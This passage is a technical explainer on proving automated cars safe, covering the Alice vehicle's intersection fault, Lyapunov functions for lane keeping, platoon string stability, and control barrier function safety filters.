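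### From two cars to a whole motorway

The theorem has a forerunner in *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), where Loos, Platzer and Nistor proved that any number of cars can drive on a motorway with any number of lanes without colliding, even while cars enter, leave and change lanes. They started with two cars in one lane, using almost the same comparison of stopping points, then extended the proof to a lane with any number of cars, a lane that cars can join or leave, and finally the whole motorway. Each stage uses the previous result, so a manufacturer could substitute its own cruise controller after proving it safe for two cars.

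Lane changes show why this build-up was necessary. A car that wants to merge could ask the car behind the gap to slow down and the car ahead of the gap to speed up. Each merge looks safe on its own. But if two cars merge at once, one ahead of a third car and one behind it, the third car may be asked to slow down for one and speed up for the other, and it cannot do both.

The 2011 result covers much more traffic than the 2025 theorem, but it requires every car on the motorway to use a suitable controller. Its rule for the following car is also stricter. That car must brake unless it has enough room for a full period of maximum acceleration, even if it would only hold its speed. In the car-following example, with 5 m added for the length of a car, the 2011 rule would make it brake at any distance below 77.3 m, while the 2025 rule lets it hold its speed from 70.9 m. Both rules are safe, but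 the newer one causes less unnecessary braking.

### A formula that looked right

The same refinement led to an error in a project with industry. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) describes software that drives a car within its lane at up to 100 km/h. Selvaraj worked at Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software. In the design, a main controller proposes an acceleration, and a simple safety controller either accepts it or brakes fully. Only the safety controller needs a proof, so the main controller can be arbitrarily complex.

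Another component supplies a critical position and a critical speed v_c, which the car must not exceed at or beyond that position. At a stop line, for example, v_c is zero. The invariant is that the remaining distance to the critical position is at least (v² − v_c²)/(2B), where v is the car's speed and B is its full braking rate. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs (900 − 100)/10 = 80 m to slow from 30 m/s to 10 m/s.

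Selvaraj and colleagues proved five versions of the design. The first, like the 2011 rule, assumes that the car might accelerate as hard as possible until the next decision. The third uses the acceleration that the main controller has proposed. Simply putting this acceleration into the old formula would be unsafe when the car brakes gently at low speed.

For example, a car at 1 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² stops after a third of a second and 16.7 cm. If the control period is half a second, the formula keeps applying the braking after the car has stopped, as if the car then rolled backwards at up to 0.5 m/s. It therefore requires only 15 cm and allows a command that takes the car over the line. The error is small in this example, but a formula that is wrong by any amount cannot support a proof. Treating a car that stops within the period as a separate case corrects the error.

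The researchers also found that a slightly different model would have hidden the mistake. If every run lasts for exactly one full control period, KeYmaera X can prove the faulty version, because the model no longer includes the moments in between. A one-line change can therefore remove the dangerous behaviour from a model without any warning from the proof checker.

Because all these conditions are formulas, the researchers could also prove that the third version never intervenes earlier than the first or the fifth, whatever the speed, braking power or control period. The fifth version works by comparing the braking the car needs with a threshold.

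The guarantee's weak point is its assumption that a critical position never appears when the car is already too close to stop. A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 5 m/s² needs at least 77 m to stop, so the theorem does not apply if a pedestrian steps into the road 40 m ahead. Selvaraj and colleagues make this assumption an explicit requirement on the component that supplies the critical position, and meeting it depends on the sensors and on predictions about other road users. The model also assumes that the car never rolls backwards, so the researchers suggest excluding steep, slippery roads from the *operational design domain*, the conditions for which the software is designed. The car must also follow each acceleration command exactly, but they acknowledge that real vehicles have delays and disturbances.

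### Why Alice got stuck at an intersection

Invariants can also reveal faults in how the parts of a driving system work together. The California Institute of Technology built a driverless vehicle called Alice for the 2007 Urban Challenge, a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA. At the qualifying event, Alice had to turn left while merging into traffic. It got stuck at a sharp corner, stopping and starting in the middle of the intersection, and nearly caused a collision.

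Wongpiromsarn and colleagues trace the problem to an interaction between three parts of the system, each working as designed. The planner produced a path with a sharp left turn. The steering controller limited how quickly the wheels could turn at low speed, to protect the steering mechanism, so Alice drifted off the path. The obstacle-avoidance system slowed the vehicle when it strayed too far from its path. At the lower speed Alice could steer even less, and the cycle continued. Thousands of hours of simulation and more than 300 miles of test driving had not revealed the fault, because it appeared only under a very specific combination of conditions.

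The researchers later proved how far Alice could stray from its path. This is a version of lane keeping, with the planned path in place of the centre line. Let y be the sideways distance from the path and θ the angle between the vehicle's heading and the path. A limit on y alone is not an inductive invariant, because a vehicle at the limit that is heading outwards will cross it. The invariant therefore has three parts:

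|y| ≤ ε,  |k₁y + k₂θ| ≤ φ,  v_min ≤ v ≤ v_max.

The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the controller reacts to each error, so the middle condition limits the steering angle it commands. This condition also ensures that at the edge, where y = ε, the vehicle's sideways speed, v sin θ, is zero or directed back towards the path, as Nagumo's condition requires. The minimum speed ensures that the vehicle can carry out the steering command despite the protective limit.

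Wongpiromsarn and colleagues proved this for a family of such sets, each with its own values of ε and φ. As Alice follows a straight segment of the path, it moves from one set into a smaller one in each control period, until the errors reach a small residual size. At the end of the segment, y and θ jump because Alice now measures them from the next segment. Alice must already have reduced its errors enough that this jump doesn't take it outside the original set.

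The proof therefore leads to precise requirements on the planner and on braking. Each segment must have a minimum length, and a sharp turn is permitted only after a long enough segment. A new path must begin at the vehicle's current position and point roughly in its current direction, and the vehicle must not be going too fast when it receives the path. The vehicle may start braking only above a certain speed, and it must release the brakes before it becomes too slow to steer.

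These requirements conflict. If the planner may use sharper turns, the car may brake only at higher speeds. The team had not worked out this trade-off before the competition and had allowed both sharp turns and low-speed braking. The researchers concluded that the fault lay in an unfortunate choice of parameters rather than in the design itself. In simulation, the vehicle completed a sharp left turn when the path met the requirements and showed the same stop-and-start behaviour when the path did not.

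The theorem limits only the distance from the path, so it rules out collisions only if the planner keeps every path far enough from obstacles. The minimum speed is a more serious restriction, because the proof covers Alice only while it keeps moving. A vehicle that has to give way at an intersection also needs a proof for stopping and setting off again.

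## What does a Lyapunov function add to an invariant?

An invariant shows that a car never leaves a set of states, but not where in the set it ends up. The proof for Alice also showed that the vehicle moved from one invariant set into a smaller one until its errors were small. A Lyapunov function provides a continuous range of such nested sets. It assigns a number to every state, and that number decreases along every motion as the vehicle approaches the target. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the method in 1892.

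### Stability, convergence and the region of attraction

The target must be an *equilibrium*, a state in which the system remains if nothing disturbs it. In lane keeping, it is driving along the centre line with no sideways motion. Three definitions describe what happens nearby:

- An equilibrium is *stable* if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that every motion starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever.
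- It is *asymptotically stable* if, in addition, every motion that starts close enough converges to it.
- Its *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the motion converges to it.

A pendulum hanging straight down is stable even without friction, because a small push produces only a small swing. With friction the swing dies out, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

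A *Lyapunov function* V is zero at the equilibrium, positive in every other state and decreasing along every motion. If the state x moves according to x′ = f(x), the last condition is

V′ = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 at every state x other than the equilibrium.

Some definitions, including the one in *Forward Invariant Cuts to Simplify Proofs of Safety* (Aréchiga, Kapinski and colleagues, 2015), require only V′ ≤ 0. This weaker condition guarantees stability but not convergence. For example, the energy of a frictionless pendulum satisfies it, but the pendulum keeps swinging and never settles.

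For any constant c, the set of states with V ≤ c is a *forward invariant set*, which means that no motion starting inside it can leave. This is because V is at most c at the start of such a motion and never rises, so it is at most c at every later time.

The strict condition also gives convergence if the set is bounded. V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it must level off. If it levelled off above zero, the state would stay away from the equilibrium forever, where V falls at some minimum rate or faster, so V would eventually become negative. V must therefore approach zero, which means the whole set belongs to the region of attraction. If V decreases only near the equilibrium, the argument still works for any c small enough that the set lies where V decreases.

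### The lane-keeping example

In a simplified version of lane keeping, the steering directly sets the car's sideways acceleration. The state then consists of the lateral error e, which is the distance from the centre line in metres, and the lateral velocity s in metres per second. The closed loop is

e′ = s,  s′ = −e − 2s.

The term −e pushes the car back towards the centre, and −2s damps its sideways motion. The car has 0.75 m of room on each side, so the unsafe states are those where e is above 0.75 or below −0.75. Take

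V = 1.5e² + es + 0.5s².

Its rate of change is

V′ = (3e + s)e′ + (e + s)s′ = (3e + s)s − (e + s)(e + 2s) = −(e² + s²),

which is negative everywhere except at the target. We can also write V as e² + 0.5(e + s)², so V is positive everywhere else and never smaller than e².

Because of this last fact, if V is at most 0.75² = 0.5625, then e² is too, and the car is within 0.75 m of the centre. The set where V ≤ 0.5625 therefore lies inside the lane, and a car in the set cannot leave it. On a graph of e against s, the set is a tilted ellipse. It touches the edge of the lane only where the car is already moving back towards the centre at 0.75 m/s, and on the centre line it includes sideways speeds of up to 1.06 m/s.

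The same function also bounds how long the car takes to recover. V is never more than 1.71 times e² + s², so it falls at a rate of at least 0.58V per second. From anywhere in the set, V drops below 0.01 within seven seconds, and the car then stays within 10 cm of the centre line. The invariant alone could not have established this guarantee, which is a liveness property with a deadline.

The drawback is that V can reject states that are perfectly safe. Suppose the car is 0.5 m from the centre and drifting outwards at 0.5 m/s. The exact solution is

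e(t) = (0.5 + t) exp(−t),

which peaks after half a second at 0.61 m, comfortably inside the lane. But V is 0.75 in the starting state. That value guarantees only that the car stays within √0.75 = 0.87 m, so V does not certify the state as safe.

A different Lyapunov function does certify this starting state. Let W = e² + 0.3(e + s)², for which W′ = −0.2(e² + s²) − 0.4(e − s)². In the starting state W is 0.55, just below the limit of 0.5625. W is never larger than V, so it certifies every state that V certifies and others. However, it gives a weaker guarantee of recovery, because its guaranteed rate of decrease is only 0.17 times its value per second. The proven time to get within 10 cm grows from seven seconds to about 23. The car moves the same way whichever function the engineers use, so V's failure to certify the starting state and W's longer recovery time both come from the analysis.

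### Decrease everywhere or only at the boundary

Any Lyapunov function yields barrier certificates. With the sign convention used earlier, h = 0.5625 − V is a barrier certificate for lane keeping, for any starting states in the certified set. A barrier certificate does not always yield a Lyapunov function, because stability requires V to decrease in every state except the target, whereas safety restricts the motion only at the boundary of the set.

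A stable car can therefore leave its lane before it settles. In the example, every starting state belongs to the region of attraction. But if the car starts 0.5 m from the centre, drifting outwards at 2 m/s, it is 1.12 m from the centre after 0.8 s. In the model it then returns smoothly to the centre, but a real car could already have hit a lorry in the next lane.

A car can also be safe without ever settling. If we remove the damping, so that s′ = −e, the quantity e² + s² stays constant. The set where it is at most 0.5625 is therefore forward invariant, and it lies inside the lane, so a car that starts in the set is provably safe. But a car at the boundary of this set weaves from one edge of the lane to the other about every three seconds, forever, which passengers would dislike.

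Engineers who need to prove only safety should be wary of requiring a Lyapunov function, because the search for one can fail for a car that is safe but never converges.

### When must a certificate exist?

*Converse theorems* state that a stable system must have a Lyapunov function. José Luis Massera proved one in 1949 for asymptotically stable equilibria of systems with sufficiently smooth equations. In a linear system, every rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables. Aréchiga and colleagues note that a stable linear system always has a quadratic Lyapunov function, and that standard software can calculate one.

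Lane keeping is simple enough to do by hand. Write V = pe² + qes + rs² with unknown p, q and r, and require V′ = −(e² + s²). Differentiating gives

V′ = −qe² + (2p − 2q − 2r)es + (q − 4r)s².

Matching the coefficients gives q = 1, r = 0.5 and p = 1.5, which is the function used above.

For nonlinear systems the theorems are much less helpful. In the example, V′ = −(e² + s²), so V equals the integral of e² + s² over the car's whole future. Proofs of converse theorems construct V from future motions in a similar way, but engineers who could calculate all those motions would hardly need V. A failed search for a Lyapunov function is therefore weak evidence that a car is unstable. The set of reachable states is always an inductive invariant of a safe system, but it is just as hard to turn into a usable formula.

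### Choosing the steering with a control-Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov function describes a closed loop whose controller is already fixed, whereas a *control-Lyapunov function* helps to design the controller. In every state except the target, at least one permitted command must make the control-Lyapunov function decrease. Zvi Artstein and Eduardo Sontag developed the theory in the 1980s and 1990s.

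Let the sideways acceleration u be free, so that s′ = u. The rate of change of V becomes

V′ = 3es + s² + (e + s)u.

If e + s is not zero, a large enough u of the right sign makes V′ negative. If e + s is zero, V′ equals −2e² whatever u is. So V is a control-Lyapunov function, provided the steering is strong enough. When e = 0.5 and s = 0.5, V′ is 1 + u, so any acceleration below −1 m/s² reduces V. The original steering rule gives −1.5 m/s². Sontag's general formula, which computes a command from V and the equations of motion, gives −2.41 m/s².

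Artstein proved a converse theorem for control-Lyapunov functions too. If the command enters a system's equations linearly, a smooth control-Lyapunov function exists exactly when some steering rule stabilises the system and varies continuously with the state, except perhaps at the target. Parking a car does not meet this condition. A car can reach any position and heading by manoeuvring back and forth, but no continuous rule based only on its present position and heading will park it from every nearby start.

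### Cutting a safety proof into parts

Many controllers switch between modes, and engineers may understand one mode well without having a certificate for the whole system. Aréchiga and colleagues added a rule called the *forward invariant cut* to KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to use this partial knowledge. The rule requires a set C that contains only safe states and that the system cannot leave once inside, such as the states of one mode where V ≤ c. Unlike an inductive invariant, C need not contain the starting states. A run that enters C stays safe forever, so engineers only have to prove that the run is safe before it enters C.

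For example, suppose a car changes lanes using a special manoeuvre of at most five seconds, then returns to lane keeping. The set C, where V ≤ 0.5625 around the new centre line, covers the rest of the drive, however long that is. The engineers still have to prove that the manoeuvre is safe and ends in C, but reachability analysis can handle a manoeuvre this short.

Aréchiga and colleagues applied the rule to a simplified model of an engine controller that must keep the air-to-fuel ratio within 10% of its ideal value. After a sensor fault, the controller runs for up to eight milliseconds without measuring the exhaust gas, then returns to feedback control. They used simulations to find a Lyapunov-like function for the feedback mode, and an automated solver checked that the system could not cross the boundary of the resulting set. Only the first few milliseconds then needed a separate proof.

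A system that switches between modes can be unstable even if each mode is stable. Each mode's Lyapunov function falls while that mode is active, but it may rise while another mode is active, and badly timed switches can make the errors grow. In a second example with two modes, each switch also changed the state abruptly. The researchers proved that every switch moved the state from one mode's invariant set into a small set around the target. This small set lay inside the first set, and the state could not leave it while the other mode was active. Another solution is a *common Lyapunov function*, a single function that decreases in every mode.

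### Lane keeping at the limits of tyre grip

A group led by J. Christian Gerdes at Stanford University has applied Lyapunov analysis to lane-keeping assistance in real cars. The system adds a small steering correction as the driver strays from the centre of the lane. A talk notice from the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, compares this to a light spring between the car and the road. Gerdes and Rossetter (2002) built a Lyapunov function from the energy of the spring, the kinetic energy of the car's sideways and turning motion, and terms that depend on the car's heading. The function gives a limit on how far the car can move sideways, so engineers can use it to choose a spring stiff enough to keep the car away from obstacles beside the lane. Rossetter and colleagues later reported experiments in which such a bound worked well, including on curved roads.

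A tyre produces sideways force when it rolls at a slight angle to its direction of travel. The force at first grows in proportion to this angle, then levels off and peaks, after which turning the wheel further produces no more force. Inside the certified set of the lane-keeping example, the steering rule never requires more than 2.25 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which tyres can easily provide on a dry road. On ice they may provide only about 1 m/s², so the linear equations and the proof no longer apply.

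Talvala and Gerdes (2008), in *Lanekeeping at the Limits of Handling*, looked for common quadratic Lyapunov functions that would cover the whole tyre curve. They found that the lane-keeping system was stable well into the nonlinear range, even when they changed the strength of the steering correction or the car's tendency to understeer or oversteer. Talvala's 2013 thesis of the same title treats the real tyre force as a scaled version of the force a linear tyre would produce. It extends the guarantee beyond the peak of the curve and includes tests on a research car with electronic steering.

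The lane-keeping example shows why scaling helps. Suppose the tyres deliver only a fraction k of the acceleration that the controller commands, so that s′ = −k(e + 2s). The original V still decreases in every state for any k between about 0.68 and 1, even if k changes over time. The set where V ≤ 0.5625 therefore remains invariant, and the engineers don't need to know the exact tyre curve. If k is 0.5, V rises in some states, so the proof fails, although a car with k constant at 0.5 would still return to the centre.

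Stability also doesn't guarantee that the car settles on the intended path. In *Design of a feedback-feedforward steering controller for accurate path tracking* (2015), Kapania and Gerdes studied a controller that steers according to the error at a point some distance ahead of the car. In a long bend, that point can lie on the path while the car itself runs steadily to one side of the path. At highway speeds and a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², the calculated offset was less than 5 cm. It grew considerably near the limits of grip, although the controller was still stable.

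In the model, feeding back the car's sideslip (the angle between where it points and where it is going) removed the offset but made the steering prone to swinging from side to side. Kapania and Gerdes instead calculated the expected sideslip in advance from the speed and the bend. This kept the original damping and removed the offset, provided the tyre model was exact. They tested the design in an Audi TTS on a racetrack, at accelerations of up to 9.5 m/s².

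### Platoons in which every car is stable

In a line of cars, or *platoon*, each car can be stable while disturbances grow from one car to the next. A platoon is *string stable* if disturbances do not grow as they travel down the line. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, explain the difference with a simple cruise controller:

v′ = (g/T − v)/τ.

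Here v is the car's speed, g is the gap to the car ahead, T is the time gap the controller tries to keep, and τ measures how slowly it responds. If the car ahead holds a constant speed, the follower settles into a steady state for any positive T and τ, so a Lyapunov function exists. String stability requires T to be at least 2τ.

Suppose both are one second. If the first car's speed rises and falls about every nine seconds, each follower repeats the pattern with swings about 15% larger than those of the car ahead. The seventh follower's swings are 2.7 times as large as the first car's, and the twentieth's would be almost 18 times as large. With a time gap of two seconds, no such pattern grows from one car to the next.

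The Lyapunov function for a single follower misses this because it describes how an initial error dies out behind a steady leader. *Multi-Objective H∞ Control for String Stability of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2021) makes the same objection to earlier Lyapunov proofs for platoons, which considered only disturbances to the starting state, even though the leader can change speed at any time. Analysing the whole platoon as one system is not enough, because the proven limit on the errors may grow with every added car. *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (2017) therefore requires limits that hold for a platoon of any length, with disturbances acting on every car.

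Commercial adaptive cruise control has performed poorly by this standard. For *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving with seven 2018 car models and fitted equations to the behaviour of each. All seven were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following distances. The researchers then drove seven cars of one model behind a leader that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead, and the last fell below 25 mph, which switched off its cruise control. The fitted equations had predicted a smaller drop, so they may understate the instability.

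The platoon test used only one model, and the seven models came from two manufacturers. Gunter and colleagues also caution that human drivers may amplify disturbances even more. But a later review by Korbmacher and colleagues also concludes that the systems in commercial cars are not string stable, because manufacturers favour smooth driving and accept slow responses. In one field experiment they describe, platoons on public roads became too unstable beyond three or four cars.

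String instability does not necessarily cause collisions. If every car kept the stopping margin from the car-following example, and none braked harder than the limit assumed in the proof, the invariant would hold however large the speed changes became, and the result would be a traffic jam. Conversely, a string-stable platoon can still crash if its cars start too close together to stop in time.

Some designers accept that disturbances will grow along a platoon in exchange for short gaps between cars. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) takes this approach, keeping the distance between cars the same at every speed. It uses a simulation of 30 vehicles to find how long a platoon can be before it requires accelerations the vehicles can't deliver.

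Errors can also grow sideways when each car steers by the one ahead. *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (2026) applies string stability in both directions at once, a combination called *mesh stability*. The sideways problem has received less attention, according to *Robust Lateral String Stability and Error Attenuation for Heterogeneous Vehicle Platoons* (2026). That paper extends an earlier analysis to platoons of different vehicles whose speeds vary. The earlier analysis compared the cars' errors at the same points along a curved path, but it assumed identical cars at constant speed.

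## How can a car be kept inside its safe set while it drives?

A *safety filter* passes the planned command when that command is provably safe and otherwise replaces it. The safety controller that Selvaraj and colleagues verified is an example, but it can only replace a command with full braking. A filter that uses a control barrier function can instead make the smallest correction that keeps the car safe.

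### The barrier condition

A *control barrier function* is a function h of the state that is at least zero on the safe set and negative outside it. In every state of the set, at least one permitted command must satisfy

h′ ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. The condition limits how quickly the margin h may shrink. With γ = 1 per second, a margin of 20 m may shrink at up to 20 m/s, but a margin of 2 m may shrink at only 2 m/s. At the boundary, where h is zero, the margin may not shrink at all, which is Nagumo's condition. A car that always obeys the condition can approach the boundary but never cross it.

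Earlier definitions, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) recount in *Control Barrier Functions*, in effect required h′ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. Car following shows why that is too strict. The stopping margin and its rate of change are

h = d − 5 + w²/16 − v²/10,  h′ = w(1 + b/8) − v(1 + a/5).

While the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the term with w is zero, so requiring h′ ≥ 0 would force the ego car to brake fully at any distance, even a kilometre behind. The term −γh avoids this by allowing a large margin to shrink quickly.

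In lane keeping, a barrier restricts the steering less than a control-Lyapunov function does, for the same reason. Let h = 0.5625 − V, where V is the first one from the lane-keeping example, and let u be the sideways acceleration that the steering produces. When the car is 10 cm from the centre line and moving parallel to it, V′ = 0.1u, so a control-Lyapunov function requires some acceleration back towards the centre. The barrier condition with γ = 1 permits any outward acceleration up to 5.5 m/s², so a driver near the middle of the lane would notice no intervention. When the car is 50 cm from the centre and drifting outwards at 0.2 m/s, the barrier condition requires at least 0.39 m/s² towards the centre.

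Ames and colleagues state two theorems about the condition, in which any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 may replace γh. A controller keeps the system in the safe set if it satisfies the condition and its commands do not jump as the state changes. If some controller can keep the system in a bounded safe set, then h satisfies the condition for at least one such function. Both theorems require h to have a non-zero slope at the boundary. The condition is therefore no stricter than safety requires, although a particular choice of γ can make it stricter.

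### Changing the planned command as little as possible

At each moment the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (u − u_plan)² subject to h′ ≥ −γh,

where u_plan is the planned command and h′ depends on u. In most vehicle models the command enters the equations linearly, so the constraint is a linear inequality and the problem is a *quadratic program*, which a car's computer can solve very quickly. With a single constraint and no limits on the command, there is even an explicit formula for the answer.

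In car following, the filter has to assume the worst about the car ahead, so it sets b = −8. The barrier condition then becomes

a ≤ 5(γh/v − 1),

and the filter applies either the planned acceleration or this limit, whichever is lower. At the example's starting speeds and a distance of 77.3 m, h is 21.35 m. With γ = 1, the limit is −1.4 m/s², so the ego car must brake gently. With γ = 2, the limit is about 2.1 m/s², slightly more than the car's greatest acceleration, so the filter changes nothing. At h = 0 the limit is −5 m/s² for every γ, exactly the braking that the car can always achieve. This shows that h is a valid barrier for these brakes.

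The choice of γ determines how early the filter intervenes. The table compares the distances the filter requires at the starting speeds with the distances required by the rule proved earlier for a controller that acts every half second.

| Command | Filter with γ = 1 | Filter with γ = 2 | Half-second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 55.9 m | 55.9 m | 55.9 m |
| Hold the speed | 85.9 m | 70.9 m | 70.9 m |
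| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 97.9 m | 76.9 m | 77.3 m |

With γ = 2, the filter lets the car accelerate about 0.4 m too early because the barrier condition assumes that the filter recalculates the command continuously, whereas the real controller holds each command for half a second. The error grows quickly with γ. With γ = 4, the filter would let the car hold its speed with a margin of 7.5 m, although at 30 m/s the car can use up 15 m in half a second. For a controller that holds its commands, γ should therefore not exceed roughly one divided by the control period, and an exact proof still needs the half-second rule.

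Ames and colleagues also show that the condition brings a system back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out of the safe set, because h must rise wherever it is negative. They consider this useful in practice. In car following, however, the brakes are already fully in use at the boundary. With h = −3 m, a speed of 30 m/s and γ = 1, the condition requires braking at 5.5 m/s², which the model does not guarantee. The recovery property holds only where the condition can still be met outside the set.

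### Cruise control with a hard and a soft constraint

A cruise controller should reach the speed that the driver has set, but only when this is safe. Ames and colleagues express the speed target with a control-Lyapunov function V and combine it with the barrier in one quadratic program:

minimise u² + pδ² subject to V′ ≤ −cV + δ and h′ ≥ −γh.

This simplified form has a single command, and c sets how quickly the car should approach its target speed. The extra variable δ allows V to fall more slowly than required, or even to rise, but the large constant p penalizes this heavily. The barrier constraint has no such variable, so safety is a hard constraint, which the controller must always satisfy, and the speed target is a soft one.

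Suppose the driver in the car-following example sets a target speed of 33 m/s. Let V = (v − 33)² and c = 1. At 30 m/s, V is 9 and V′ is −6a, so the speed target alone would require accelerating at 1.5 m/s² or more. With γ = 1 and a distance of 77.3 m, the barrier requires braking at 1.4 m/s² or more. No command satisfies both, so δ rises to almost 18 and the car brakes at 1.4 m/s². Once the distance has grown enough, δ falls and the car speeds up again. The program doesn't have to switch between separate modes for following and free driving.

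Ames and colleagues describe an experiment with small wheeled robots in which one robot followed another while staying in its lane. The barrier for following was h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the robot ahead and τ is the time gap to maintain. This barrier is simpler than the stopping margin, but it can fail when the brakes are weak.

### Why distance alone is not enough

The obvious barrier for car following is h = d − 5, the distance in excess of the minimum. Its rate of change is w − v, which does not contain the acceleration a, so the condition h′ ≥ −γh depends only on the current distance and speeds. No choice of a changes whether the condition holds at that moment, so it cannot be used to choose the command.

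*High-order barriers* solve this by differentiating again. Define

h₂ = h′ + γ₁h

and require h₂′ ≥ −γ₂h₂. For the distance barrier, h₂ = w − v + γ₁(d − 5), and its derivative does contain a. Keeping h₂ at or above zero limits how fast the cars may close in at a given distance, which in turn keeps h at or above zero. If γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, h is an *exponential* barrier. The two conditions combine into

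h″ + (γ₁ + γ₂)h′ + γ₁γ₂h ≥ 0,

which resembles the equation of a heavily damped spring that returns to rest without overshooting.

Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026) emphasise in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* that this method makes invariant only the states in the set h ≥ 0 where h₂ ≥ 0 as well. In their example, an object must stop short of a wall, and the protected set limits its speed more tightly as it gets closer. They also want a second, fail-safe limit that still holds after another car cuts in and breaches the first, and they design a barrier that acts like a stiffening spring.

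Unlike a spring, brakes cannot always supply the necessary force. In the doomed state from earlier, the cars are 25 m apart and the ego car drives at 30 m/s behind a car at 10 m/s. With γ₁ = 1, h₂ = −20 + 20 = 0, so the high-order barrier classifies the state as safe. To stay safe, however, the ego car would have to brake at 20 m/s² even if the car ahead held its speed, which is four times what its brakes can guarantee. A smaller γ₁ excludes this state, but when the ego car is faster, the condition at the boundary h₂ = 0 still requires it to brake at least as hard as the car ahead. If that car brakes at 8 m/s², the ego car's 5 m/s² is not enough. The stopping margin avoids both problems because it includes the speeds and braking limits of the two cars.

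### When no permitted command is safe

A function that describes a plausible safe set is only a candidate barrier until someone proves that the car's brakes and steering can satisfy the barrier condition in every state of the set. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) reports that no general method produces a valid barrier when braking and steering are limited, and that engineers often use unproved candidates. A filter built on an unproved candidate works until its quadratic program has no solution, and then the safety guarantee is lost.

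Barriers that are each valid on their own can also conflict. Suppose the tyres can produce at most 6 m/s² of total acceleration on a wet road. One barrier requires the car to brake at 5 m/s² to avoid the vehicle ahead, while another requires it to accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² to stay in its lane. The tyres can meet either demand alone, but meeting both requires √(5² + 4²) ≈ 6.4 m/s². An engineer can add a slack variable to the barrier constraints so that the program always has a solution, but that solution may violate a barrier.

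One remedy is to build the barrier from a manoeuvre that the car can certainly perform. Ames and colleagues choose an evading manoeuvre, such as hard braking or swerving, and a quantity that must not fall below zero. They define h as the lowest value this quantity would reach if the car began the manoeuvre now. Whenever h is at least zero, the car has at least one safe command, which is to begin the manoeuvre.

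This recipe recovers the invariant for car following. The quantity is d − 5, the manoeuvre is braking at 5 m/s², and the car ahead is assumed to brake at 8 m/s². The smallest value of d − 5 occurs either immediately or when both cars have stopped, so it is at least zero exactly when d ≥ 5 and the stopping margin is at least zero, which are the two conditions of the invariant. For more complicated vehicles, there may be no formula for the lowest value. A computer can then simulate the manoeuvre, but the filter also requires how the result changes with each state variable, and the calculation becomes harder with more variables.

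### Lane keeping and cruise control together

Many cars can steer and control their speed automatically at the same time. Proving each function safe separately is not enough, because the car's speed changes how it responds to steering, and its sideways and turning motion changes its forward speed. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) proves that separate controllers for the two functions remain safe when both are active.

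In one design, a contract links the lane-keeping controller and the cruise controller. The lane-keeping controller assumes that the speed stays between 15 and 30 m/s. It guarantees that the car stays within 0.9 m of the lane's centre, moves sideways at no more than 1 m/s and turns at no more than 0.3 rad/s. The cruise controller assumes these limits on sideways speed and turning rate and guarantees the range of speeds. All the limits hold at the start, and each controller keeps its own limits for as long as the other does, so neither can be the first to fail. The reasoning is therefore not circular, even though each guarantee depends on the other.

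Under the contract, the product of sideways speed and turning rate can increase the car's forward acceleration by up to 0.3 m/s², so the cruise controller has to keep that much braking in reserve. The researchers limited braking to a quarter of gravity, or 2.45 m/s². With their values for air resistance at the lowest speed, about 2.25 m/s² is left for the safety argument.

The cruise specification required the car to stay at least 1.8 seconds of travel plus 10 cm behind the car ahead. Xu, Grizzle and colleagues point out that this rule cannot serve as the barrier. Full braking at 2.45 m/s² reduces the required distance by 1.8 × 2.45 = 4.4 m each second. If the car is already at the minimum distance and the gap is closing faster than 4.4 m/s, the car will break the rule even under full braking. The researchers therefore added a further distance that depends on both cars' speeds. They derived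 it from the physics of braking because a general computer search gave distances long enough to encourage other cars to cut in. For lane keeping, a computer search did find a suitable polynomial, which accounts for bends that turn the road at up to 0.1 rad/s and steering angles of at most 0.06 rad, or about 3.4°.

Two quadratic programs, one for the steering and one for the wheel force, then enforce the barriers. Both have explicit solutions, so they take no more computation than a classic controller. A manufacturer can also keep its existing lane-keeping or cruise controller and use the barriers only to correct that controller's commands. Because the proof depends only on the contract, different suppliers can provide the two functions.

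The researchers tested the design in CarSim, a vehicle simulator used in industry, with a much more detailed model than the one in the proof. The car started at 18 m/s, 65 m behind a car travelling at 17 m/s, with a target speed of 22 m/s. It reached the target within seven seconds, slowed down for the car ahead, and later sped up and slowed down again. It stayed within every limit throughout, including when the road's curvature changed abruptly. One simulated drive is modest evidence that the theorem's guarantee holds in a more realistic model, and the researchers leave tests on a full-sized car to future work.

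The cruise barrier assumes that the car ahead never drives slower than 15 m/s and never brakes harder than a quarter of gravity. The proof therefore doesn't cover an emergency stop by the car ahead, and a car with this system would still need separate emergency braking. The lateral model treats tyre forces as linear and omits the limit on combined braking and cornering, which is reasonable on a dry road at the gentle accelerations in the specification.

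### Barriers that always leave a way to brake

A filter is *recursively feasible* if every command it permits leads to a state where it can again find a permitted command. Many filters lack this property because they check only one step ahead. They require the margin after the next step to be at least (1 − λ) times the present margin, where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h, brakes at up to 6 m/s² and recalculates its command every 0.1 s. With λ = 0.2, this condition doesn't require braking until the margin, here the distance to the vehicle, falls below about 7 m, although the car needs 16 m to stop.

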